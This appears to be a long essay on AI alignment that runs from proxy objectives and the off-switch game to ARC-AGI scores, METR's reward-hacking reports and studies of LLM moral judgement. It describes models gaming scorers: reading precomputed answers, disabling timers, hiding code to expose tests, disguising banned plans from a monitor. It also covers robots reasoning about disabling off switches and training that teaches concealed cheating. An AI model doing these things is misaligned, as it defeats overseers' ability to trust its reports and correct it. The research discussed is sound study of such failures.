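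An objective may be dangerous even if nothing is missing from it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines objectives that give a little credit for something useful only as a means. Suppose, with invented figures, that a charity's program earns 100 points for each operation it pays for, and that saving up for one takes 100 days. It also earns 5 points for every day its bank account is full. Paying for operations earns about 1 point a day and keeping the money earns 5, so the program never pays for an operation. The objective includes the right goal and gives it by far the largest reward, but the mistake of adding a small reward for a full account determines what the program does.

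### Stopping early, or asking again

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they called Goldilocks' Law. With even a little information about what people want, pursuing some objective will be better than doing nothing, provided the machine stays close enough to a harmless starting behaviour. The town's machine illustrates this when it stops at (8, 2). But limiting a machine's skill also limits the good it can do.

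Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered two other remedies. A machine that leaves unmentioned attributes as it found them would keep two units in the river and stop at (8, 2) by itself. But it would need to know which attributes to leave alone, and they admitted that this set is presumably large and unknown.

Their other remedy is for people to change the proxy as they see the results. At (8, 2) the town could instruct the machine to count only the river's water. The machine would then move water back, and the value would peak at 4.47 when it reached (5, 5), the best division possible. If nobody returned until (2, 8), the value would have fallen to 4.24 again. The proof that this remedy improves the outcome requires that the machine waste nothing and change the world slowly enough for people to react. Wiener's warning also depended on whether the operator could intervene in time. Against a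 machine that might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the safest instruction in their model is to switch it off immediately.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed the more ambitious remedy of no longer giving machines fixed objectives. A machine's only aim would be to satisfy human preferences. It would start out uncertain what these are and treat what people do as evidence about them. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) describes two models of this idea. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows at the start. The off-switch game is used to study whether such a robot would let its owner turn it off.

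Suppose a robot calculates that an action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. If it acts at once, the average result is 8 − 4 = 4. If it waits and the owner blocks the action whenever it is bad, the average is 8. The robot has a reason to leave its off switch working because the owner's decision gives it information it lacks. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

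The result also depends on the owner's judgement. If she wrongly blocks 40 per cent of good actions and permits 40 per cent of bad ones, waiting is worth 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2 on average, which is less than acting at once, so the calculation now favours disabling the switch. An official with 2.4 minutes to approve each decision might easily make that many mistakes, so the remedy still needs the "realistic human processing" that Johnson and Kobler demanded.

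Learning the objective has its own difficulties. Soares compared it to recognising cats in a video, which programmers achieved by training a system on examples because they could not write down a definition. To show how examples can mislead, he repeated a well-known story about a program trained to detect tanks hidden among trees. All the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and all those without on a sunny day, so the program learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Similarly, a designer who gave a machine many examples of happy people might never think to include a mechanical figure labelled worthless.

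Soares wanted the machine to notice such gaps and ask about them. Without a sense of which gaps matter, it might ask so many questions about wind patterns and altitude that its owners stop answering before it asks whether happy people need brains. This is Dreyfus's problem of relevance applied to choosing questions. A machine with a detailed model of people might already have the information to rank the questions sensibly, and Soares saw the remaining difficulty as getting it to use that information in the right way.

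Nayebi estimated how many messages people and machines must exchange to reach agreement. Even if both are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, his method needs a number of messages that grows in proportion to the number of possible situations. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are over a billion possibilities. He also proved that every method requires a great deal of communication when there are very many tasks or participants, although he identified special conditions that make agreement easier. His results cover the general case, and people who share a language and a way of life start much closer to agreement than his theorems require.

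### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Both of these models treat a person's preferences as the target, so a machine might find it easier to change the preferences than to satisfy them. Soares noted that a machine that models its owner could rate highly a plan to manipulate her into wanting something easier to provide. A simple ban on influencing her would not work, because every question the machine asks influences her a little. The same difficulty appears in Tribe's example of plastic trees, since people who grow used to them stop wanting real ones.

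In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad questioned whether machines should follow human preferences at all, pointing out that some people are sadists. A designer could exclude the sadists' preferences, but only by applying a standard other than preference.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued more broadly that preferences do not fully capture human values, and that fitting one utility function to them ignores the possibility that some values have no common scale. They proposed that an AI system should meet standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. For example, a pupil may prefer a tutoring program that writes his essays for him, but the standards of a good tutor require it to help him learn. A defender of preferences can reply that better information about the pupil would show that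 he also wants to pass his exams. That reply fails if he does not care about passing, and it gives no guidance when he and his parents want different things.

The people who negotiate standards for a role may leave something out, however. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) agreed that values are a better target than preferences, but listed four obstacles to reaching it. Someone must have the authority to choose the values. A short list of values leaves too much to interpretation, while a long one contains conflicts. Values change over time. And designers may be unable to teach a machine all the exceptions and background assumptions.

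Van Lier and colleagues concluded that full alignment is impossible and that designers should aim to make the remaining failures acceptable. They compared this to building a playground, where children will fall but need not fall far or onto concrete. The comparison is persuasive if small errors in a machine's values cause small harms. Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile contradicts that assumption, as does Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem wherever its conditions hold. Unlike a playground, a machine can search for ways to satisfy its specification, including dangerous ones.

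### Had these researchers read the early critics?

Later writers often say Wiener anticipated all this. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, put his sentence about the purpose "which we really desire" beside Russell's warning about imperfectly aligned objectives. Nayebi also credits Wiener with anticipating the problem in 1960. Russell acknowledged the debt in *Human Compatible*, which discusses Wiener's paper and recounts how Samuel's checkers program prompted it.

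The other works give less support to a direct line of descent. Soares did not cite Wiener, Neisser or Weizenbaum, and he cited Hubert Dreyfus, with his brother Stuart, only as a source for the story about the tanks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and Marklund and colleagues cited none of the four. Yudkowsky cited one critic from the 1970s, Drew McDermott, but McDermott's 1976 paper attacked wishful thinking among his fellow AI researchers.

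A missing citation does not prove that someone found an idea independently. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cited *Human Compatible* and thanked Russell for his help, as did Marklund and colleagues, so Wiener's argument may have reached both groups through him. Some of the resemblance also comes from shared stories. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell opened with the story of King Midas, who starved after everything he touched turned to gold. That story makes the same point as *The Monkey's Paw*.

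The case for independent rediscovery is stronger where later researchers reached an idea by a different route. Soares came to the problem of relevance by asking how a machine should choose its questions, whereas Dreyfus had come to it from a philosophical account of everyday life. Samuel, who thought Wiener's fears misplaced, had ruled out a score that merely counted the squares on the board, which already guarded against what Soares called an unforeseen maximum. Soares also worried that a few people who controlled very powerful machines could control humanity's future, much as Wiener had worried about governing machines.

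Wiener's argument is the closest to the restated objection, because it did not need step 2 either. Neisser expected trouble because machines were shallow, but Soares would still worry about a machine that understood every human motive unless it also acted on those motives. Nothing in Russell's or Soares's work corresponds to Weizenbaum's moral objection, because they asked how to build a machine that people could safely trust with important decisions.

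## Does better abstract reasoning widen what a machine pursues?

Neisser attributed the narrowness of machines to their lack of human growth, emotion and mixed motives, and Dreyfus attributed it to their lack of the bodily and social needs that make some facts matter more to people than others. Wiener, Russell and Soares attributed it to the machine's objective. On their account, a machine that reasons better will pursue the same incomplete goal more effectively, and under the conditions of the theorem on omitted variables it will do more damage to whatever the goal leaves out.

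Neither Neisser nor Dreyfus claimed that skill at abstract reasoning would solve the problem by itself. *System 2 Reasoning for Human-AI Alignment* (2024) comes closer to that claim. It argues that people can align machines with human aims only if the machines can carry an abstract structure over to new settings and adjust their reasoning to context and feedback. It calls these abilities essential, which is weaker than calling them sufficient. But if machines pursue too little mainly because they lack these abilities, machines that acquire them should pursue more. Machines have improved so quickly on tests of abstraction since 2025 that researchers can begin to check whether this happens.

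### Puzzles with unstated rules

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first of these tests, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, each first grid contains several blue shapes, and each second grid contains only the largest, painted red. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones is little help. Solving them takes something close to the ability to form concepts and generalise, which Kelly and Selfridge called the most controversial subject in their field.

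Machines were poor at abstract reasoning for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best scores on the earlier ARC-AGI-1 test stayed at around 34 per cent. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76 per cent, or 88 per cent with far more computing.

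Chollet and colleagues had begun work on a successor, ARC-AGI-2, in late 2021, partly because brute-force search could solve many of the original puzzles. The new puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. People who tried the puzzles solved about two thirds of the test grids. In May 2025 the released version of o3 scored 3.0 per cent, and the researchers considered scores below 5 per cent not meaningful. *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists scores of 92.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 that November.

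Part of this rise may come from practice. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) said it believed developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on a dense sample of similar puzzles. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's own code for colours, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although nobody had given it the code. Such training may raise a model's scores without making it much better at unfamiliar problems.

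### Games with unstated goals

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to make such practice less useful. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions, so the player has to work out what each control does and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it. The often repeated statement that humans solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that everyone does.

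A machine's score on each level is the number of actions a typical successful person takes divided by the number the machine takes, squared. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and the machine needs 20, the machine gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, so a machine that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using five times as many actions as a person, would score under 0.3 per cent. Low scores are therefore hard to tell apart, and the rise from a low score to a high one looks steeper than it would if the test counted finished levels.

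Even so, the change in 2026 was large. The best model at the test's release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's own tools for preserving the model's earlier reasoning. The leaderboard lists GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, close to the second score, so the 100 per cent it gives GPT-6.2 in November probably does not come from the standard set-up either.

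Scores depend heavily on such details. The test's software discarded the oldest messages once a conversation grew too long, so a model could lose what it had learned about a game. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the software retained the model's reasoning and compressed old messages instead of deleting them. Some of the earlier failures therefore resulted from lost memory rather than poor abstraction.

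Astra also found its own terms for describing a game, which Samuel had wanted from his checkers program but could not get. For each game, it invented a shorthand that recorded where the objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. With OpenAI's tools, it used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels. The claim that machines cannot form concepts and apply them to new cases no longer holds for problems of this kind.

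The tests give much less evidence about the other meaning of "abstract reasoning", the ability to ask what a goal is for. The foundation lists goal-setting among the skills that ARC-AGI-3 measures, but a designer has already chosen the goal, and the standard instructions include the sentence "Your goal is to win." A model can work out that it wins by moving a block onto a square without evaluating whether winning is worth the trouble, and it would lose points if it stopped to do so. ARC Prize noted that the games have closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

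The foundation's paper describes another limit, close to Neisser's line between technical and social decisions. It argued in the spring of 2026 that reasoning models can automate work where they know enough about the field and the field supplies an exact check on answers. Computer code that must pass a test meets the second condition, but choosing a foster family does not, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a machine would choose one.

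### A model that knew it was cheating

Researchers have also found the clearest cases of a capable machine pursuing too little in tasks with exact checks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models programming and research tasks and scores the results automatically. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes what o3 did when asked to write a fast program whose output would be compared with a known correct answer. The code o3 wrote searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring software had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled the mechanism the scorer needed to time it properly, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

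Such behaviour is older than language models. METR mentions a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and exploited the game's scoring. It had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were, so it could not have known what its designers intended, and a critic could fairly blame its narrowness on that ignorance.

Ignorance explains o3's conduct less well. When METR asked whether one of its plans adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR also added instructions to another prompt and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

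This is close to what Soares predicted, a machine that can describe what its makers intended but does something else. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably replied that its cheating fit the user's intention, so it may have misunderstood what the user wanted. METR also acknowledged that a model might treat a test as a game in which finding an unorthodox solution is part of the challenge, and that o3 could probably tell that the story about the scientists was contrived.

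Dreyfus could also reply that METR had already told o3 what to consider by asking about the user's intention. He had argued that machines would fail to pick out what matters, not that they would fail to answer once someone else had done so. Neisser could say that o3 is just what he had in mind, because it describes the user's motives accurately without having them. The result counts most heavily against the view that a machine would serve human purposes as soon as it could understand them.

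### The same model at 11 hours and at 270

A year later, the problem had grown enough to spoil a measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

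| How METR counts a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest is based on the assumption that a model that cheated would otherwise have failed, which may be unfair to it, and the highest includes credit for work the model did not do. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR wrote that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

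The GPT-5.6 model family also reached 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, so a big gain in abstraction coincided with more cheating. That is only one comparison, and METR warned that the prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect the cheating rate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation which also found that OpenAI's agents had devoted much of their effort to an evaluation's scorer.

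The word "cheating" can suggest an intent to deceive that these counts do not establish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* without necessarily implying such intent, and the American standards agency NIST (2025) drew a similar distinction. A loophole can spoil a test whatever the model intended, because the result no longer measures what the evaluator wanted. A count of exploited loopholes does not show whether models are willing to break the spirit of an instruction.

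### Most of the time, models do what people meant

METR found cheating in only 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on its broad set of software tasks, though it may have missed some. If o3 simply pursued higher scores, it should have cheated wherever it could. People rarely have to spell out every condition when they give language models everyday instructions, whereas Wiener thought the programmer of a war machine would have to. METR noted that current models have a fairly nuanced understanding of what their designers want.

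The rate of cheating was more than 43 times higher, at roughly 30 per cent, on a second set of tasks, which concerned AI research. On one of those tasks, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggested as one explanation that the model could see the whole scoring function on the second set, which made it easier to get around and may have prompted the model to try. The second set may also have been harder. The low rate on the first set therefore partly reflects how few opportunities it offered for cheating.

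These results do not fit the picture of a machine with one fixed objective function, like Samuel's checkers program. Nobody writes such a function into a language model, and METR pointed out that o3 receives no reward for doing well on an evaluation. Its habits come from training, which partly rewards high scores on tasks that a computer can check and partly teaches the model to follow instructions. METR thought its tests probably resembled the first kind of training more. A model may therefore behave like the monkey's paw when a task has a scorer and like a sensible assistant when the task is to edit a letter.

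Defenders of such systems have a good argument, because developers can change what they reward. Wiener warned about machines whose purpose nobody could correct in time, whereas a company that finds cheating in a test can train the next version differently.

### Training the cheating away

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to run alignment research. Groups of five AI agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, looked at the scores and tried again, for up to two days. They worked on ten alignment failures, including reward hacking.

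The scoring method guarded against the narrowness that the early critics complained of. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents' score was a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap to a perfect result on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities on any of three other tests.

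For all ten failures, the leading method did better than the untrained model on a further test that the agents never saw. Gains were similar on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic, where the work took place, reports that the methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over to other tests, which supports the general worry about proxies.

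The study shows that developers can reduce failures they already know how to measure. It is weaker evidence that they can prevent the cheating METR saw, which arose in strong models working on long tasks. The target model for reward hacking was small, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last when a model is further trained extensively on other tasks. They also acknowledged that some failures have no test yet because they are new or rare, the same weakness Wiener had seen in failsafe devices.

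The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to get a higher score through random variation. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 was among the methods reported in the study, and the researchers noted that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

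Training can also teach a model to conceal cheating. METR warned that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating discourages cheating but also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. It preferred to fix the loophole in the scorer. By 2026 it was treating open misbehaviour as partly reassuring, since a developer that could see this much would probably also notice something worse. A sudden drop in detected cheating would be harder to interpret, because the model might be cheating less or hiding it better.

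### How to separate not understanding from not acting

METR's question to o3 comes closest to testing whether a machine fails to understand a value or understands it and does not act on it. But METR asked after the plan existed, and a model may judge a finished plan differently from one it is about to make. A better experiment would use separate copies of the same model.

The experimenter prepares 100 tasks in which the score omits something the user cares about. One copy of the machine is shown two plans for each task, one of which raises the score but harms what the score omits, and is asked which plan the user would reject. A group of people answers the same question to provide the standard. A second copy carries out the tasks without having seen the plans. A third carries them out with an added instruction that states the omitted value. In the invented results below, three machines do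 equally badly without the added instruction, but for different reasons.

| Machine | Names the plan users reject | Sacrifices the value when working | Still does so when told of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not understand the value | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Understands it but does not think of it | 95 | 60 | 10 |
| Understands it but does not act on it | 95 | 60 | 55 |

The first machine is only guessing between the two plans. The second has the knowledge but fails to see when it is relevant, which is Dreyfus's problem. Adding one sentence fixes both, provided somebody knows which sentence to add. The third is the machine that Soares feared. On METR's evidence, o3 resembled the third machine on some tasks, since plain instructions hardly helped.

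The tasks should go beyond programming, because METR's evidence comes from software and AI research tasks, while the early critics worried about neighbourhoods, patients and defendants. An experimenter could ask a model to route Johnson and Kobler's highway, score it only on cost and journey time, and include a letter from the residents of the old town in the files. A model that understood the letter and acted on it would at least tell the commissioner about the 300 homes. The job would also have to look like ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

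Researchers could then run the same tasks on a series of models with ARC-AGI-2 scores from 3 per cent to over 90 per cent. If a lack of understanding was the obstacle, the second column should fall as the first rises. If Wiener and Soares were right, the second column would stay the same, or rise too as the models became better at finding ways to raise the score.

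## Do current language models decide as utilitarians?

When o3 tampered with a scorer, it was utilitarian at most in the loose sense of pursuing one measurable result and disregarding what the user wanted. A follower of Bentham could condemn the tampering, so it is weak evidence of whether language models follow utilitarianism as a moral theory. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving models questionnaires and dilemmas, most of which psychologists designed for people.

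### A scale with two halves

Psychologists used to test for utilitarian thinking mainly with sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by killing one. People who accepted the killing tended to score higher for psychopathy, which was puzzling because utilitarians are supposed to care about everyone. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) explained this by arguing that such dilemmas measure only half of utilitarianism.

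Their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale consists of nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern impartial beneficence, giving equal weight to everyone's well-being, including that of distant strangers. Four concern instrumental harm, the willingness to harm some people for the greater good. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, which used the scale, reprints the statements. According to one beneficence statement, people must sacrifice their own leg if nothing else will save another person's life in an emergency. According to one harm statement, it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

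A thorough utilitarian agrees with both halves of the scale, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. Kahane and colleagues found that moral philosophers' scores on the two halves were closely linked, but that ordinary people's were independent. Empathy was associated with higher beneficence scores, and mild psychopathic traits with higher harm scores. A machine would therefore need high scores on both halves to resemble a utilitarian.

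Preferring to save more lives rather than fewer, other things being equal, also doesn't make a machine utilitarian, because nearly everyone has that preference. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, found that GPT-4 and three other models had it when they judged accidents involving driverless cars, as did people.

### Fifteen models on the scale

In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to 15 models from 2023 and 2024. They worded the instructions in six ways, some with the scale reversed, to cancel out any tendency to pick high numbers. Each model answered every version ten times. The researchers discarded 5 of the 30 average scores because the underlying answers varied too much.

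| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Ordinary people | 3.65 | 3.31 |

None of these models resembles a utilitarian. Of the 11 models with a usable score for acceptance of instrumental harm, nine scored significantly lower than ordinary people, and only one, the small Yi-6B, scored higher. Marraffini and colleagues found the same pattern with 90 new statements that three experts in utilitarianism had checked.

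They also concluded that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence. That is true of the small models, but GPT-4 scored almost the same as ordinary people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored lower. The human scores came from 282 people, most of whom had attended college, though a survey of more than 15,000 people in Latin America gave similar averages.

Agreeing with a general statement also differs from deciding a case. Kahane and colleagues noted that many people like the idea of promoting everyone's happiness until they see what it requires. A model that rejects torture in a questionnaire might still recommend a policy that sacrifices a few people to help many.

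### A preference for doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, used more realistic cases, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that they gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and compared the answers with those of 285 Americans.

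In the collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought, the models were more altruistic than the human participants. In the moral dilemmas, they usually recommended doing nothing, even where acting might have helped more people, and they did so more often than the participants did. They favoured inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, so strict respect for rules does not explain it.

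A later test shows why this is evidence against utilitarian decision-making. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents each of 218 dilemmas in two versions. In one example, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first version the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to give it. In the second the friend will go ahead unless someone objects, and the question is whether to object. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer alive in one case and dead in the other. A utilitarian would prefer the same outcome each time, and so would answer "yes" to one version and "no" to the other.

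Across eight models, the share of double "no" answers ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini also answered "yes" to both versions in another 23 per cent of cases, which makes its low figure less impressive. These rates probably overstate the problem, since Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed. On a random sample of all their dilemmas, the average rate was 17 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent on the selected ones.

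Lee and colleagues call the double "no" a bias, but someone who thinks it worse to do harm than to allow it could defend both answers. She might refuse to order a killing and also think it is not her place to prevent one. The other bias that Cheung and colleagues found is harder to defend, because most of the models leaned towards the word "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

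Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to chatbot training. They found the biases in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in the version from before that training. These models may therefore be cautious because their developers tried to make them agreeable and harmless, and different training could remove that caution.

### How far the wording decides

In a 2025 study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, OpenAI's o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, suggesting that reasoning models may be more utilitarian. Himmelreich repeated the experiment in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), using four OpenAI models and four wordings of each dilemma.

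In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. GPT-4o said yes 14 per cent of the time when the prompt merely named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", and every time when the prompt described the situation. Himmelreich concluded that the low figure came mostly from refusals to give advice and evasive answers, and that reasoning did not make models more utilitarian in the trolley problem.

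The footbridge is a better test, because many people who reject utilitarianism would still pull the lever. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing under any wording. The reasoning model o3-mini endorsed it 2 per cent of the time with the original wording and 71 per cent when the prompt described the scene. The non-reasoning model GPT-4o-mini endorsed it 0 per cent of the time when asked whether the user should push and 92 per cent when asked whether pushing was morally permissible. These questions differ because an act can be permissible without being required, but for a utilitarian, saving the greater number is required whenever nothing else is at stake.

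GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to the original trolley prompt fell from 30 to 14 per cent in nine days, with no change in the model's version number. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that just relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers. They argued that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

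Newer models seem steadier when a scenario is reworded. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Ten scenarios came in two wordings, and every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten. Ten is a small sample, and Madur wrote the scenarios without having ethicists check them.

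Madur also had each model name the moral theory behind its verdict. Gemini 3 Flash labelled about 59 per cent of its answers utilitarian, while GPT-5.5 most often named deontology (duty-based ethics). Yet without extended reasoning, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. Turning on extended reasoning changed a model's verdict in 1 to 9 per cent of scenarios and the theory it named in 9 to 19 per cent. The named theory therefore looks more like a description added to the verdict than a rule that produced it. Jeremy, by contrast, was utilitarian by design, because it reached every verdict by adding up pleasures.

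### Models in groups

A model may also make different moral judgments in a group than alone. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had GPT-4.1 and five open models rate how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model first answered alone, and then two or three copies of it discussed the case for up to six rounds.

Groups of models were more accepting than single models when the dilemma involved harming someone directly, as in the footbridge case. Their odds of giving a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 64 per cent. Groups answered much like single models when the harm was indirect.

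Human groups also become more accepting, and Keshmirian and colleagues report evidence that this is because they pay more attention to consequences. The models' scores on the Oxford scale suggest a less admirable change, since five of the six accepted instrumental harm significantly more in groups, while none showed a significant rise in impartial beneficence and three showed a fall. However, the text of the paper that tested the models reports a rise in beneficence for all of them taken together, so its evidence on that half of the scale is unclear. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall outcomes, which is contrary to utilitarianism. These groups may be better described as "more permissive" than "more utilitarian".

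### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The studies discussed so far compare models' answers with a theory. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead tried to work out what each model values from many of its choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then had 23 models choose between pairs of these events by replying "A" or "B".

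Because a model does not always choose the same way, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much that utility fluctuates. The chance that the model prefers x to y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose x has an average of 1.0, y has 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.18. The difference of 0.6 divided by √0.36 is 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the averages and variances to some of the choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were better for larger models. The largest also had circular preferences, choosing x over y, y over z and z over x, in under 1 per cent of the trios tested.

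Mazeika and colleagues then calculated exchange rates. For each good, such as lives in a particular country, they fitted a curve to the utility of having N units of it:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If a is 1 for two countries, and b is 0 for the first and 2.3 for the second, then one life in the second country has the same utility as ten in the first, since ln(10) is about 2.3. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan roughly as much as ten in the United States, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

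If these estimates are right, GPT-4o is not a utilitarian. Bentham counted each person equally, so his exchange rate between lives is always one to one. The curve also doesn't fit his theory, because going from 10 lives to 100 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 10, whereas for Bentham it would add ten times as much. Having a utility function means only that an agent's choices fit one consistent ranking, and a perfectly selfish agent could have one.

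### What a fitted function leaves open

A utility function can fit a model's choices well even if the model does not compute utilities when it chooses, just as an economist can fit one to the receipts of a shopper who has never calculated anything. Mazeika and colleagues offered two further pieces of evidence. They could estimate the fitted utilities from the model's internal activity, and when they asked open questions, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The first result shows that the model contains this information, but not that it uses the information to decide. The second is better evidence because the models answered freely instead of choosing between two options, though it leaves many answers unexplained.

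The method also assumes that goods are commensurable, because a language model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot reply that two goods have no rate of exchange. A utility model could closely fit the choices of a person with an absolute prohibition on torture, if she ranked every outcome that involved torture below every outcome that did not, but the exchange rates calculated from it would misrepresent her.

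*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) supports the finding that models choose consistently but weakens the conclusions people might draw from it. It fitted utilities to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. As its title indicates, those preferences failed to work as incentives when the researchers examined the models' behaviour.

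Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, examined models' numerical estimates of what a person wants. For example, if someone would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for an umbrella, she should pay $20 to exchange the umbrella for the lamp. The models' estimates broke such rules so often that no single utility function could represent them. The two results are compatible because a ranking depends only on the order of items, while prices also depend on the distances between them. An exchange rate between lives depends on those distances too, so it is less reliable than the ranking behind it.

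### When the model has to act

None of these studies shows what a model will do when it has a task, tools and something to lose. Researchers have begun to test this, mostly in simulations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) has an agent, a model that can take actions through software, monitor an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. The agent must either act with a single command or wait for a human, and both choices could do harm. The paper treats both as defensible, so it judges the agent on whether it decides consistently.

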